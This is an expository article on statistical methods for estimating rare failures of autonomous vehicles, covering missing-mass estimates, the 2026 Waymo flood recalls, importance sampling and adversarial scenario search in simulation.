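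## Estimating how many rare scenarios remain unseen

A fleet's recordings contain indirect evidence about scenarios the fleet has never encountered. If many types of event appear only once in the recordings, other types have probably not appeared at all. Statisticians can use such counts to estimate how much is missing. How a team should use the estimate depends on the kind of rarity involved.

### Three kinds of rarity

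For each type of scenario *i*, let *e*ᵢ be the number of encounters per mile and *f*ᵢ the share of them that end in failure. Then

failures per mile = Σ *e*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ

A scenario type can contribute little to this sum because cars rarely encounter it or because they rarely fail when they do. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), who work at the driving-system developer Mobileye, illustrate rare encounters with a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road facing oncoming traffic. A car might meet this scene so rarely that failing every time would barely change its average failure rate. The stopped school bus is an example of rare failures, since Waymo's cars meet buses often and pass few of them illegally.

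Suppose a fleet encounters the fallen rider once in 100 million miles and always fails, and encounters a stopped bus every 1,000 miles and fails once in 100,000 encounters. Each scenario causes one failure per 100 million miles. A single staged test would expose the problem with the fallen rider, but only if someone thought to stage it. Staged tests would almost certainly miss the problem with the bus, though it would eventually show up in the fleet's driving record.

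The third kind of rarity is a type that nobody has described. It contributes to the sum like any other, but no engineer can estimate its *e* or *f* or write a test for it. Such a type can consist of ordinary things. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross if they mean to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car has to stay until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain this combination.

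### The long-tail argument

Scenario types that are individually very rare can be common in total. If there are 10,000 such types and a car meets each once in 10 million miles, it meets one of them every 1,000 miles on average. If engineers fix how the software handles 100 of the types, they eliminate 1% of the problem encounters, so the average distance between those encounters grows only to about 1,010 miles.

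*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) makes the argument by comparing two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles and fixes every surprise it sees.

| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between encounters with any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Types seen in a billion miles | all 100, about 10 times each | about 1,000, nearly all once |
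| Miles between surprises after the fixes | no surprises left | 1.01 million |

The same testing removes the whole problem in the first case but only 1% of it in the second. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that if very rare types account for a large share of surprises (a heavy tail), developers may not reach acceptable safety through a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

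Koopman's argument depends on the shape of the distribution, and one of his slides has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In both of his worlds, all types are equally rare. A common alternative is a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common type has a probability proportional to *i*⁻ᵝ. A smaller *β* means a heavier tail. With *β* = 2 and no limit on the number of types, fixing the 100 most common types removes 99.4% of surprises. With *β* = 1.25, it removes about 73%. To remove 99%, engineers would have to fix 61 types if *β* = 2 and about 57 million if *β* = 1.25.

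Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, use both values. They favour 1.25 because it makes their simple model of training improve about as slowly as large language models do, not because they measured it in traffic. Their analysis also suggests that seeing a rare type is easier than learning it. The number of examples needed to see a type of probability *p* grows as 1/*p*. In their model, the number needed to learn it grows as 1/*p*², because noise from the common examples obscures the rare one, so a type ten times as rare would need a hundred times as much training data.

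The long-tail argument also assumes that each fix removes only one type. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, calculate what happens if a repair can remove a whole group of related failures. They start with *M* failing scenarios, reveal one at random in each round of development, and let a repair succeed with probability *p*. The expected number of rounds needed to fix everything one scenario at a time is

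(*M*/*p*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*M*)

If engineers repair scenarios in groups, the number of groups *K* replaces *M*, and *p* becomes the probability of repairing a whole group. Repairing 1,000 scenarios one at a time with a 50% success rate takes about 15,000 rounds, while repairing them in 100 groups of ten takes about 2,100, even with a 25% success rate. The sum grows slowly, but the last few scenarios still take up much of the time because the team has to wait for them to appear.

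The advantage depends on each repair covering its whole group of scenarios. Waymo's June 2026 remedy for freeway construction zones targeted a whole class of scenarios, but three of its cars still entered a closure in November. Chang and colleagues also assume that all scenarios are equally common and that no repair undoes an earlier one. They acknowledge that both assumptions are optimistic.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye agree with Koopman that the tail of rare scenarios is heavy, but they disagree about whether anyone can list what is in it. They call it "enumerable" with tools that name and retrieve classes of failure, while Koopman considers the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes. Fleet data can distinguish between Koopman's two hypothetical worlds, though they can't settle that dispute. A billion miles would produce about 1,000 surprises in either world. In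 the first, practically none of those surprises would be the only one of its type, and in the second, about 990 would be.

### The Good–Turing estimate

At Bletchley Park in the 1940s, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the missing mass from such one-off events, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The missing mass is the total probability of all types that have not yet appeared in a sample.

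Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 300 of them are the only one of their type. Each of those 300 would have been of a new type to a team that had seen only the other 9,999 events. This suggests that about 3% of future unusual events will also be of types not yet in the log.

The algebra confirms this. If type *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that it is still missing after *n* independent events is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The expected missing mass is therefore

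*M*(*n*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

The chance that type *i* appears exactly once is *n* × *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of one-off types, *K*₁, and dividing by *n* gives

E[*K*₁]/*n* = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ = *M*(*n* − 1)

*Forking* (2026) uses this identity in a study of overfitting. Because of the identity, the share of one-off events is an unbiased estimate of the missing mass for a log one event shorter, a negligible difference at 10,000 events. The estimate doesn't require knowing the probabilities or the number of types.

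Suppose 60 types appeared exactly twice. The sampling error of the 3% estimate is then about 0.4 percentage points either way. The reasoning behind the 3% also puts the total probability of types seen exactly once at about 2 × 60/10,000 = 1.2%, so roughly 4% of future events will belong to types that the team has seen at most once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on this idea for machine learning systems, counting states with too little data as well as states with none. The statistician Anne Chao's lower bound on the number of unseen types is about 300²/(2 × 60) = 750.

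There is no corresponding upper bound on the number of unseen types. The missing 3% could include 30,000 types or 30 million, and the data would look much the same if each were far too rare to appear twice in the log. But a team can track how quickly the estimate falls as the log grows. With ten times as many events, 3% would drop to about 0.9% under a Zipf distribution with *β* = 2 and to about 1.9% with *β* = 1.25. If the estimate hardly fell, the fleet would be in something like Koopman's second world.

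The estimate covers the types of event the fleet has not yet seen, not the types the car would fail to handle. A car may handle most unseen types well, for example by slowing down for anything it does not recognise, and it may fail on types the fleet has seen many times.

### What counts as a type, and a world that changes

Like a coverage figure, the estimate depends on how finely the team divides events into types. These invented counts show the same 10,000 events sorted in three ways.

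| Example of a type | One-off events | Estimated share of future events of unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| Water on the road | 20 | 0.2% |
| Water on the road, limit of 40 mph or more | 300 | 3% |
| The same, with depth, light, lane and traffic specified | 6,000 | 60% |

All of these figures are correct, since each measures something different. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort recorded highway traffic into catalogues of different sizes. They found that the more closely the categories fit the traffic, the more data a team needs before it can call the catalogue complete. A developer can therefore get a reassuring number by using broad categories, so the team should settle on a catalogue before calculating the estimate.

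The derivation also assumes that events are independent and that their probabilities stay the same. Waymo started service in Denver in September 2026 and was still testing its cars in snow two months later, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A log from Phoenix can't be used to estimate how many new scenarios a Denver winter will bring. New software releases also change the probabilities, because cars that drive differently get into different situations.

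Events that come in clusters cause a less obvious error. If one storm strands five cars, the log contains five events of the same type, so the type doesn't count as a one-off even though the fleet has seen only one such storm. Counting storms instead of cars would make the type a one-off and raise the estimate.

### Collecting every type

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to decide when a list of scenario types is complete. It treats this as a coupon collector's problem, like that of a football fan who buys random stickers until an album is full. A test team sorts its recorded scenarios into types and calculates how often each occurs. It then adds a hypothetical unseen type with an assumed probability, *p*(new), and scales the other probabilities down so that they all still sum to 1. A computer draws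 scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times to find the number of draws, *S*, that is enough in 95% of the runs. If the team has recorded more than *S* scenarios without finding a new type, it may stop collecting.

For a highway example with 15 known types, *S* is 2,991 when *p*(new) is 1 in 1,000 and 29,966 when it is 1 in 10,000. Both are very close to 3/*p*(new), the rule of three from the school-bus calculation. This is because the 15 known types are common enough to turn up long before the hypothetical new one. At 1 in 100,000, Hauer and colleagues report 332,544, about 11% more than the exact formula gives for a single type that rare.

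Their fourth example has 30 types of city scenario in 50,000 recordings, and the rarest types make up only 1 in 10,000. With *p*(new) also at 1 in 10,000, a team needs 47,876 recordings for 95% confidence that the list is complete and 63,862 for 99%, so the 50,000 recordings are enough only for 95%. Hauer and colleagues invented this distribution and two of the other three to see how a distribution's shape affects the result.

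The method assigns a probability of about 1/*R* to a scenario type that occurs once in *R* recordings, and a 95% chance of drawing that type takes about 3*R* recordings. The team has only *R*, so a single one-off type means it must keep collecting. A log with 300 one-offs would fail the test by a wide margin, but the test would not show how much was missing. If the distribution of scenario types has a heavy tail, there would always be another one-off, and the collection might never end.

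The probabilities are also per scenario, not per mile. If a car goes through ten scenarios a mile, a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 of them turns up every 1,000 miles, which is not rare. Ruling out a type that turns up once in 100 million miles would take about 3 billion scenarios, or 300 million miles of driving.

### What 170 million miles can show

A team can avoid the problem of listing types by counting outcomes, such as crashes or deaths, over all the miles its fleet has driven. Undescribed types then count in proportion to how often the cars met them. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how many miles this would take for deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet with no deaths could claim with 95% confidence to be no more deadly than human drivers after

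3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Measuring the rate to within 20% would take far longer. The relative error of a count of *k* deaths is about 1.96/√*k*, so the fleet would have to record 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 400 years to cover that distance.

In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one participant accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving one hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 625 million miles a year at the same speed. It would pass 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. Koopman replied in December 2025 that the miles might not combine into one result, because software updates and changes in the surroundings could make earlier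 miles irrelevant, and the human rate itself varies widely with the circumstances.

Waymo's driverless mileage is still below the smaller figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, published after the flood recall in spring 2026, puts it at 170 million miles. Human drivers at the national average would have caused about 1.9 deaths over that distance, with a 16% chance of causing none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore not establish that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

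More common outcomes are easier to compare. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once in a million miles, they would have had 170 in the same 170 million miles. If a fleet had 85, its rate would plausibly be between 40% and 62% of the human rate. The Los Angeles Times also reports that Waymo claims to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. The precision of that ratio depends on the number of crashes it is based on. If human drivers would have had 130 such crashes and Waymo had 10, the true ratio would plausibly be between 7 and 27. If the numbers were 13 and 1, it could be as low as 2.3. In both cases Waymo would probably be safer, provided that the human drivers in the comparison faced similar roads and conditions.

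Such studies can't show that a particular rare type of scenario is harmless, because the fleet may never have met it. A fleet has an 18% chance of driving 170 million miles without meeting a type that occurs once every 100 million miles on average. The studies also leave out failures that happen to hurt nobody, including the most striking failure of 2026.

### The floods of 2026

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads its software might slow for a flooded lane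 without stopping.

Flooding was already a known scenario type for Waymo, which had paused its San Francisco service in December 2025 because of a flash flood warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). Exposure to floods was rare, and Waymo may have lacked a finer distinction between slow and fast roads, a gap that a catalogue listing only "flooded road" would not have revealed.

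From 20 April, Waymo's interim remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. It did not change how the cars responded to water. Waymo told NHTSA in the report of 6 May that it was still developing the final remedy. No final remedy appears to have become public by late November, although Waymo may have amended its filing without press coverage. The Los Angeles Times' article of 23 November mentions only the added weather limits and the software safeguards that Waymo had said it was working on.

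The limits failed in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the storm had flooded streets before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory, one of the signals the company uses. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the paper, was in a Waymo car that got stuck three times. By her account, it drove into one flooded road at normal speed and later took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge while cars in the other lane got through. The first incident differs from the defect in the recall, in which the car detected the water and slowed. In Atlanta, the car may not have detected the water at all before entering that road.

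Waymo had more warning in San Francisco on 18 November. It had watched the storm for hours and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Downtown received 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918, and the mayor said that at least five Waymo cars were stranded. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that the company suspended service at around 11 a.m., after the streets flooded.

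At least one of those cars stopped at the water, as the San Antonio car should have. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes water spouting from manholes and the stopped car blocking one of the few passable lanes. An Austin car had also stopped at water in early May, while human drivers in the next lane crossed it without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. These incidents show that stopping for every flood creates a different problem on a busy street, not that the recalled defect had returned.

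### When narrowing the operating conditions works

Restrictions like Waymo's reduce exposure and leave the failure rate in each encounter unchanged. If a warning keeps the cars away from a share *a* of all encounters, the remaining failures per mile are

*e* × (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose a fleet would meet 200 flooded roads a year and fail at 40% of them. If warnings let it avoid 150 of them, the failures drop from 80 to 20. To prevent 99% of the failures this way, the fleet would need advance warning of 99% of the encounters. Narrowing therefore works well only against conditions that a company can recognise in advance.

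The warning also has to come early enough for cars already on the road to get out of the way. On 18 November, Waymo's fleet was smaller than usual but still on the streets when the water rose. On 23 November, the company stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storms. WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo cited forecasts of heavy rain and exceptionally high tides. Tides can be predicted far in advance, so a pause can remove nearly all exposure to tidal flooding.

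A broad restriction can protect against types of scenario that nobody has described. After California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, the company withdrew them from freeways in every state, the Los Angeles Times reports. This keeps the cars away from freeway closures, police traffic breaks and any freeway scenarios the company has not yet encountered. The limits in the flood recall are much narrower, so they leave the cars exposed to more unknown types of scenario. They also disrupt service less, since a fleet withdrawn whenever anything unusual might happen would provide few rides.

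While the restriction lasts, the fleet gathers few recordings of the excluded conditions. Its log may then contain fewer events seen only once, which would lower the Good–Turing estimate, but that estimate covers only the conditions in which the cars still drive. It would not apply to freeways if Waymo returned to them.

Koopman recommends remote assistants for encounters that no forecast prevents, because they can supply common sense when the software meets something new. He notes that this works only if the car detects when it needs help, and if the assistant understands the scene and has the time and the controls to resolve it. A storm puts many cars in difficulty at once, so a company also needs enough assistants to help them all. Barmann reports that one rider in San Francisco on 18 November wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could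 no longer reach support.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main, and got no answer. Controls based on weather can't keep a car from encountering such flooding. The car would have to detect the water itself, judge whether it could cross, and find somewhere to stop without blocking the road.

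## Searching for rare failures in simulation

A fleet might drive for years before it encounters a burst water main, but a team can simulate one in an afternoon. The team can also have a program vary the simulated traffic and weather until the driving software fails. This kind of search can show that the software fails in some situation, and how, but not how often it would fail on real roads, because the program is designed to find failures.

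DriveFuzz is a tool that repeatedly alters scenarios and reruns them. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran it 1,000 times on Autoware, an open-source driving system, and 169 runs ended in a failure such as a collision or a red-light violation. Engineers can learn a lot from those 169 runs, but the 16.9% failure rate applies only to the search and doesn't measure how often Autoware would fail in ordinary traffic.

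### Why plain sampling is slow

The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios with the frequencies they have in real traffic, run them and count the failures. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo sampling. If each run fails with probability *μ*, the number of failures in *n* independent runs has mean *nμ* and variance *nμ*(1 − *μ*). The standard error of the estimated rate, as a share of the rate itself, is therefore

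relative error = √((1 − *μ*)/(*nμ*)) ≈ 1/√(*nμ*)

A relative error of 10% requires *nμ* = 100, or about 100 observed failures. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁶, that takes 10⁸ runs. One machine would need about 2,500 years to complete them at 13 minutes per run, the average for one set of CARLA scenarios described earlier. A relative error of 1% takes 10¹⁰ runs, the same number calculated in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022).

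### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic, and let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the car fails in it and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

*μ* = Σ *p*(*x*) *I*(*x*)

The team now chooses another distribution, *q*(*x*), in which dangerous scenarios are more frequent. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

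*μ* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *I*(*x*)

The right-hand side is the average of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *I*(*x*) when the scenarios come from *q*. So the team draws *n* scenarios from *q*, runs them and calculates

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*xᵢ*) *I*(*xᵢ*), with weights *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

If *q* makes a failure a thousand times more common than it is in traffic, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as *q* gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, a condition that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states explicitly.

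That condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a car's true failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per drive, and it fails only when the vehicle ahead brakes hard on a wet road or when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

| Situation | Real frequency, *p* | Frequency under narrow *q* | Weight | Frequency under broad *q* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
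| Pedestrian | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 | 10% | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |

With the broad *q*, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 580 runs instead of 100 million. With the narrow *q*, 10,000 runs produce about 1,000 braking failures and almost certainly no pedestrian failures. The team then reports a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ with a standard error of 3%, although the true rate is five times as high.

The narrow *q* meets the condition because a pedestrian failure can still appear. This happens in about one of every 140 such studies, and the failure's weight of 1.1 then raises the estimate to more than 100 times the true rate. These rare overestimates make the estimate correct on average. A team that runs the study once will probably get the low figure and see nothing wrong in its data.

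A program that looks only for failures easily produces a narrow *q*, because it is rewarded as much for repeating the easiest failure as for finding a new one. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that estimation often needs a *q* with several peaks, so its method learns several distributions and mixes them.

The ideal *q* would draw only failures, in proportion to their real frequencies (here 20% braking and 80% pedestrian). Every weight would then equal *μ*, so a single run would give the exact failure rate. But to construct this *q*, a team would already need to know every failure and the rate it was trying to estimate. Practical methods approximate it from failures they have found. They need many of them, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), so finding failures is often the first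 step in estimating their rate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes one way to combine the failures, a mixture built around the most likely failure in each dangerous region.

Long scenarios are harder still, because the weight of a run is the product of one ratio per time step. Even if a method limits each ratio to 2, the weight can exceed a million after 20 steps, so a few runs can dominate the average. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, though a well-designed *q* can reduce it.

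### Two ways to search for failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) treats this search as a game in which a program changes the surroundings one step at a time. Fuzzing tools such as DriveFuzz usually change whole scenarios, and many imitate evolution by keeping the most promising ones and altering them.

| | Adaptive stress testing | Evolutionary fuzzing |
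|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds at this moment | The current set of scenarios |
| Action | Change the surroundings for one step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration | Alter or combine scenarios to make new ones |
| Reward | Log-probability of each change, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure | How close each run came to a failure |
| Stopping rule | A run ends at a failure or a time limit, and the search ends when its budget of runs is spent | The search ends after a fixed number of generations |

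The reward uses logarithms because the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum that the program can collect step by step. Suppose a pedestrian can cause a collision either by making three unusual moves, each with probability 0.1, or by making one extreme move with probability 0.0001. The first path has a probability of 0.001 and scores −6.9, while the second scores −9.2, so the program chooses the first.

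In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. They compared a tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which changes to make. The network found failures that were more likely to occur, and it needed fewer calls to the simulator. Neither method needs access to the internals of the driving software. According to *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021), the simulator only has to report whether a failure occurred and how likely each step was.

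The most likely path to failure can account for only a tiny part of the total probability of failure. If that path has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and ten million other paths to failure have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ each, the total is about 10⁻³, a million times the probability of the path the search finds.

The traffic-law fuzzer in *LawBreaker* (2022) starts with 20 scenarios and runs for 20 generations, for a total of 420 tests per search. It produced 77 accident scenarios for version 5.0 of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and 96 for version 6.0, which drove more aggressively. Each version had its own search, so the totals don't show how many of the 77 accidents would still happen with version 6.0.

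### Traffic trained to estimate a crash rate

In the best-known attempt to estimate a crash rate this way, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to behave normally most of the time and dangerously at selected moments (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Nature, 2023).

The study contains both kinds of search. In a first experiment, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car and received a reward of 20 for every crash and nothing otherwise, which is enough to find crashes. To estimate their rate, the researchers used a different reward,

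*r* = −*I* × *W* × *W*(training)

where *I* is 1 if the run ends in a crash, *W* is the weight *p*/*q* under the distribution the network is learning, and *W*(training) is the weight under a fixed distribution that generates the training runs. Averaged over those runs, *I* × *W* × *W*(training) equals the average of *I* × *W*² under the learned distribution. This is the part of the estimate's variance that depends on *q*, so a network that maximises the reward makes the estimate more precise.

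Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the first task because almost all moments in traffic are harmless, and the network learns nothing about crashes from them. The method is called "dense" because Feng and colleagues removed the moments with no near-term risk of a crash, 99.3% of the total in the crash-finding experiment, and trained only on the rest.

The main simulation covered 400 metres of a two-lane highway, where the tested car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs in ordinary traffic. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million tests with plain sampling and about 91,000 with the trained traffic, some 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, and the weights corrected the estimate for this. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million simulations in ordinary traffic, and the crash rate from those runs agreed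 with the trained-traffic estimate within the precision of the two.

In one variant, the network generated its own training runs from the distribution it was learning. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the method underestimated the crash rate. The narrow *q* in the invented example had also made crashes more common and the estimate less accurate.

The team then drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while plain sampling would have needed over 20 million on each. The largest claimed speed-up, about 100,000-fold, comes from these track tests. It has less support than the simulation result because nobody can run 20 million tests on a track to check it. In simulated drives of 25 km, the speed-up was about 940-fold. All these ratios compare numbers of tests and exclude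 the computing time needed to train the virtual vehicles. The study varied only road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, so a car that fails in heavy rain could still have done well.

### Near misses and generated scenarios

Several newer methods are designed to find failures faster. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, present Foresee, which starts from simulated drives that ended without a failure. It uses the recorded positions and speeds to forecast moments when a small change might have caused a collision. It then extracts a few seconds around each of these moments, changes the model or steering of a nearby vehicle, and reruns the clip.

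With ten-second clips and up to four moments per drive, Foresee found about 94 collisions for the driving system InterFuser in 6.4 hours. An exhaustive search around every second of the same drives found 233 in 66.5 hours, so Foresee found 40% of the known collisions in a tenth of the time. It also found 31 failures in drives where DriveFuzz had found none, close to the 33 that DriveFuzz had contributed. Foresee gives no failure rate because it doesn't record how likely its changes are in real traffic.

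Other researchers have language models write the scenarios. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a language model drafts formal requirements for a dangerous encounter and a solver computes movements that satisfy them. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often in the resulting scenarios than in the scenes the solver started from. *Text2Scenario* (2025) describes testing four driving systems with 368 scenarios generated from text. One of them, Apollo, timed out surprisingly often, possibly because the software linking it to the simulator lost its connection, so some apparent failures may be unrelated to its driving.

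Image generators can turn such scenarios into camera footage for training. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that training on scenes aimed at a particular planner cut collisions from 28.0% to 12.2% of test runs for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), training on a different set of generated scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's only from 66.7% to 65.2%. It would be unwise to compare the two methods by their final collision rates, because SparseDrive's initial rates were very different even though both papers appear to use the same benchmark.

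### When the real frequencies are unknown

Importance sampling avoids drawing scenarios from *p*, but its weights still depend on *p*. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the team assumed, the true failure rate in the invented example is 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, and more runs will only make the wrong estimate of 10⁻⁶ more precise. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) notes that most studies approximate *p* with a standard family of heavy-tailed distributions. These are fitted mostly to ordinary driving, but the failures depend on extremes that the data barely contain. Types of scenario that nobody has seen are missing from *p* altogether.

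If *p* turns out to be wrong, a team that has kept its runs can put the corrected *p* into the weights and recalculate the rate without rerunning the simulations, provided that *q* covered the relevant failures. It can also calculate the rate under several plausible versions of *p* and report the range. This shows how much the rate depends on *p*, though it can't show which version is right.

An error in *p* can also distort a comparison between two releases, even though both use the same *p*. The error cancels only if the releases fail in the same situations. If the old release fails when the car ahead brakes and the new one fails when a pedestrian steps out, the safer release is the one that fails in the rarer situation, and the team may not know which situation is rarer.

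### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A search that is free to move pedestrians can always place one directly in front of the car. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that adaptive stress testing tends to discover failures the car could not have avoided, and to repeat the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a larger and more varied set of failures.

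*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares the tested car with a model of a careful and competent driver, a standard from UN Regulation 157. A collision counts against the driving software only if the model would have avoided it in the same encounter. Its generator, CARS, trains other vehicles to cause such collisions.

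The main driver model classified 88.7% of the collisions that CARS produced as avoidable, about twice the share for the best competing generator. Two other driver models classified 79.7% and 97.1% as avoidable, and 73.8% were avoidable according to all three. For German roundabouts, the main model's figure fell to 57.5%. The reference driver responds by braking, so the method may classify a collision as unavoidable when the car should have steered away.

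A collision that the tested car could have avoided may still be implausible. Foresee picks a vehicle's new steering angle at random from the simulator's full range, so the vehicle may swerve in a way that hardly any driver would. More drastic changes also tend to produce more failures. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a competing method moved the attacking vehicle a median of 23.7 metres, compared with 9.4 metres for the paper's own method, and caused more failures on one dataset. A search therefore shouldn't be judged only by how many failures it finds. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a method that generates traffic backwards from a collision. The method starts from probable collisions because random ones can lead to unrealistic movements.

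An engineer looking for faults can discard unavoidable collisions, but an estimate of the crash rate has to include them, since they injure people too. Implausible collisions need no special treatment in importance sampling, because their *p* is close to zero and an accurate weight removes almost all their influence.

### Whether old failures still test a new release

A scenario tuned against one release may depend on details of how that release drives. For example, if the car brakes late at a junction, the search may time a cyclist to arrive at that moment. A later release that brakes half a second earlier would pass, but it might still hit a cyclist who also arrives half a second earlier.

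No one seems to have published a measurement of how many tuned scenarios still make the next release of the same software fail. The closest evidence comes from *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark that put two learned planners through a series of updates, 12 times each, and tested them on 56 scenarios. The table compares each planner's results in log replay before the first update and after the last. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

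| Planner | Failed before, still failed after | Passed before, failed after |
|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 232 of 288 (81%) | 146 of 384 (38%) |
| Diffusion Planner | 73 of 96 (76%) | 107 of 576 (19%) |

Most scenarios that the original planner failed therefore still exposed failures after the updates. But a suite made up only of such scenarios would have missed all 146 of PlanTF's new failures and all 107 of Diffusion Planner's. PlanTF originally failed 24 scenarios. In each of its four main runs, 14 or 15 of these passed after at least one update, but across all 12 runs fewer than five per run passed at the end, so a team that retired a scenario as soon as it passed would often have retired it too early. These scenarios were apparently not tuned to make the original planners fail, so tuned ones could stop exposing failures sooner.

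Attacks tuned to one driving system vary in how well they work on others. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes fixed patterns added to camera images to mislead a particular planner. They had some effect on planners of the same family but almost none on planners with a different architecture. Attacks based on traffic seem to transfer better. In *Challenger* (2025), a substantial share of the generated scenes that defeated one end-to-end system also defeated others, though one collision among several samples was enough to count as a defeat. Scenarios from *ScenePilot* (2026) caused collisions in 89.3% of runs on average across three controllers. Attacks should transfer better between successive releases of one system, which usually have more in common than these systems do, unless the developer trained the new release on the old failures.

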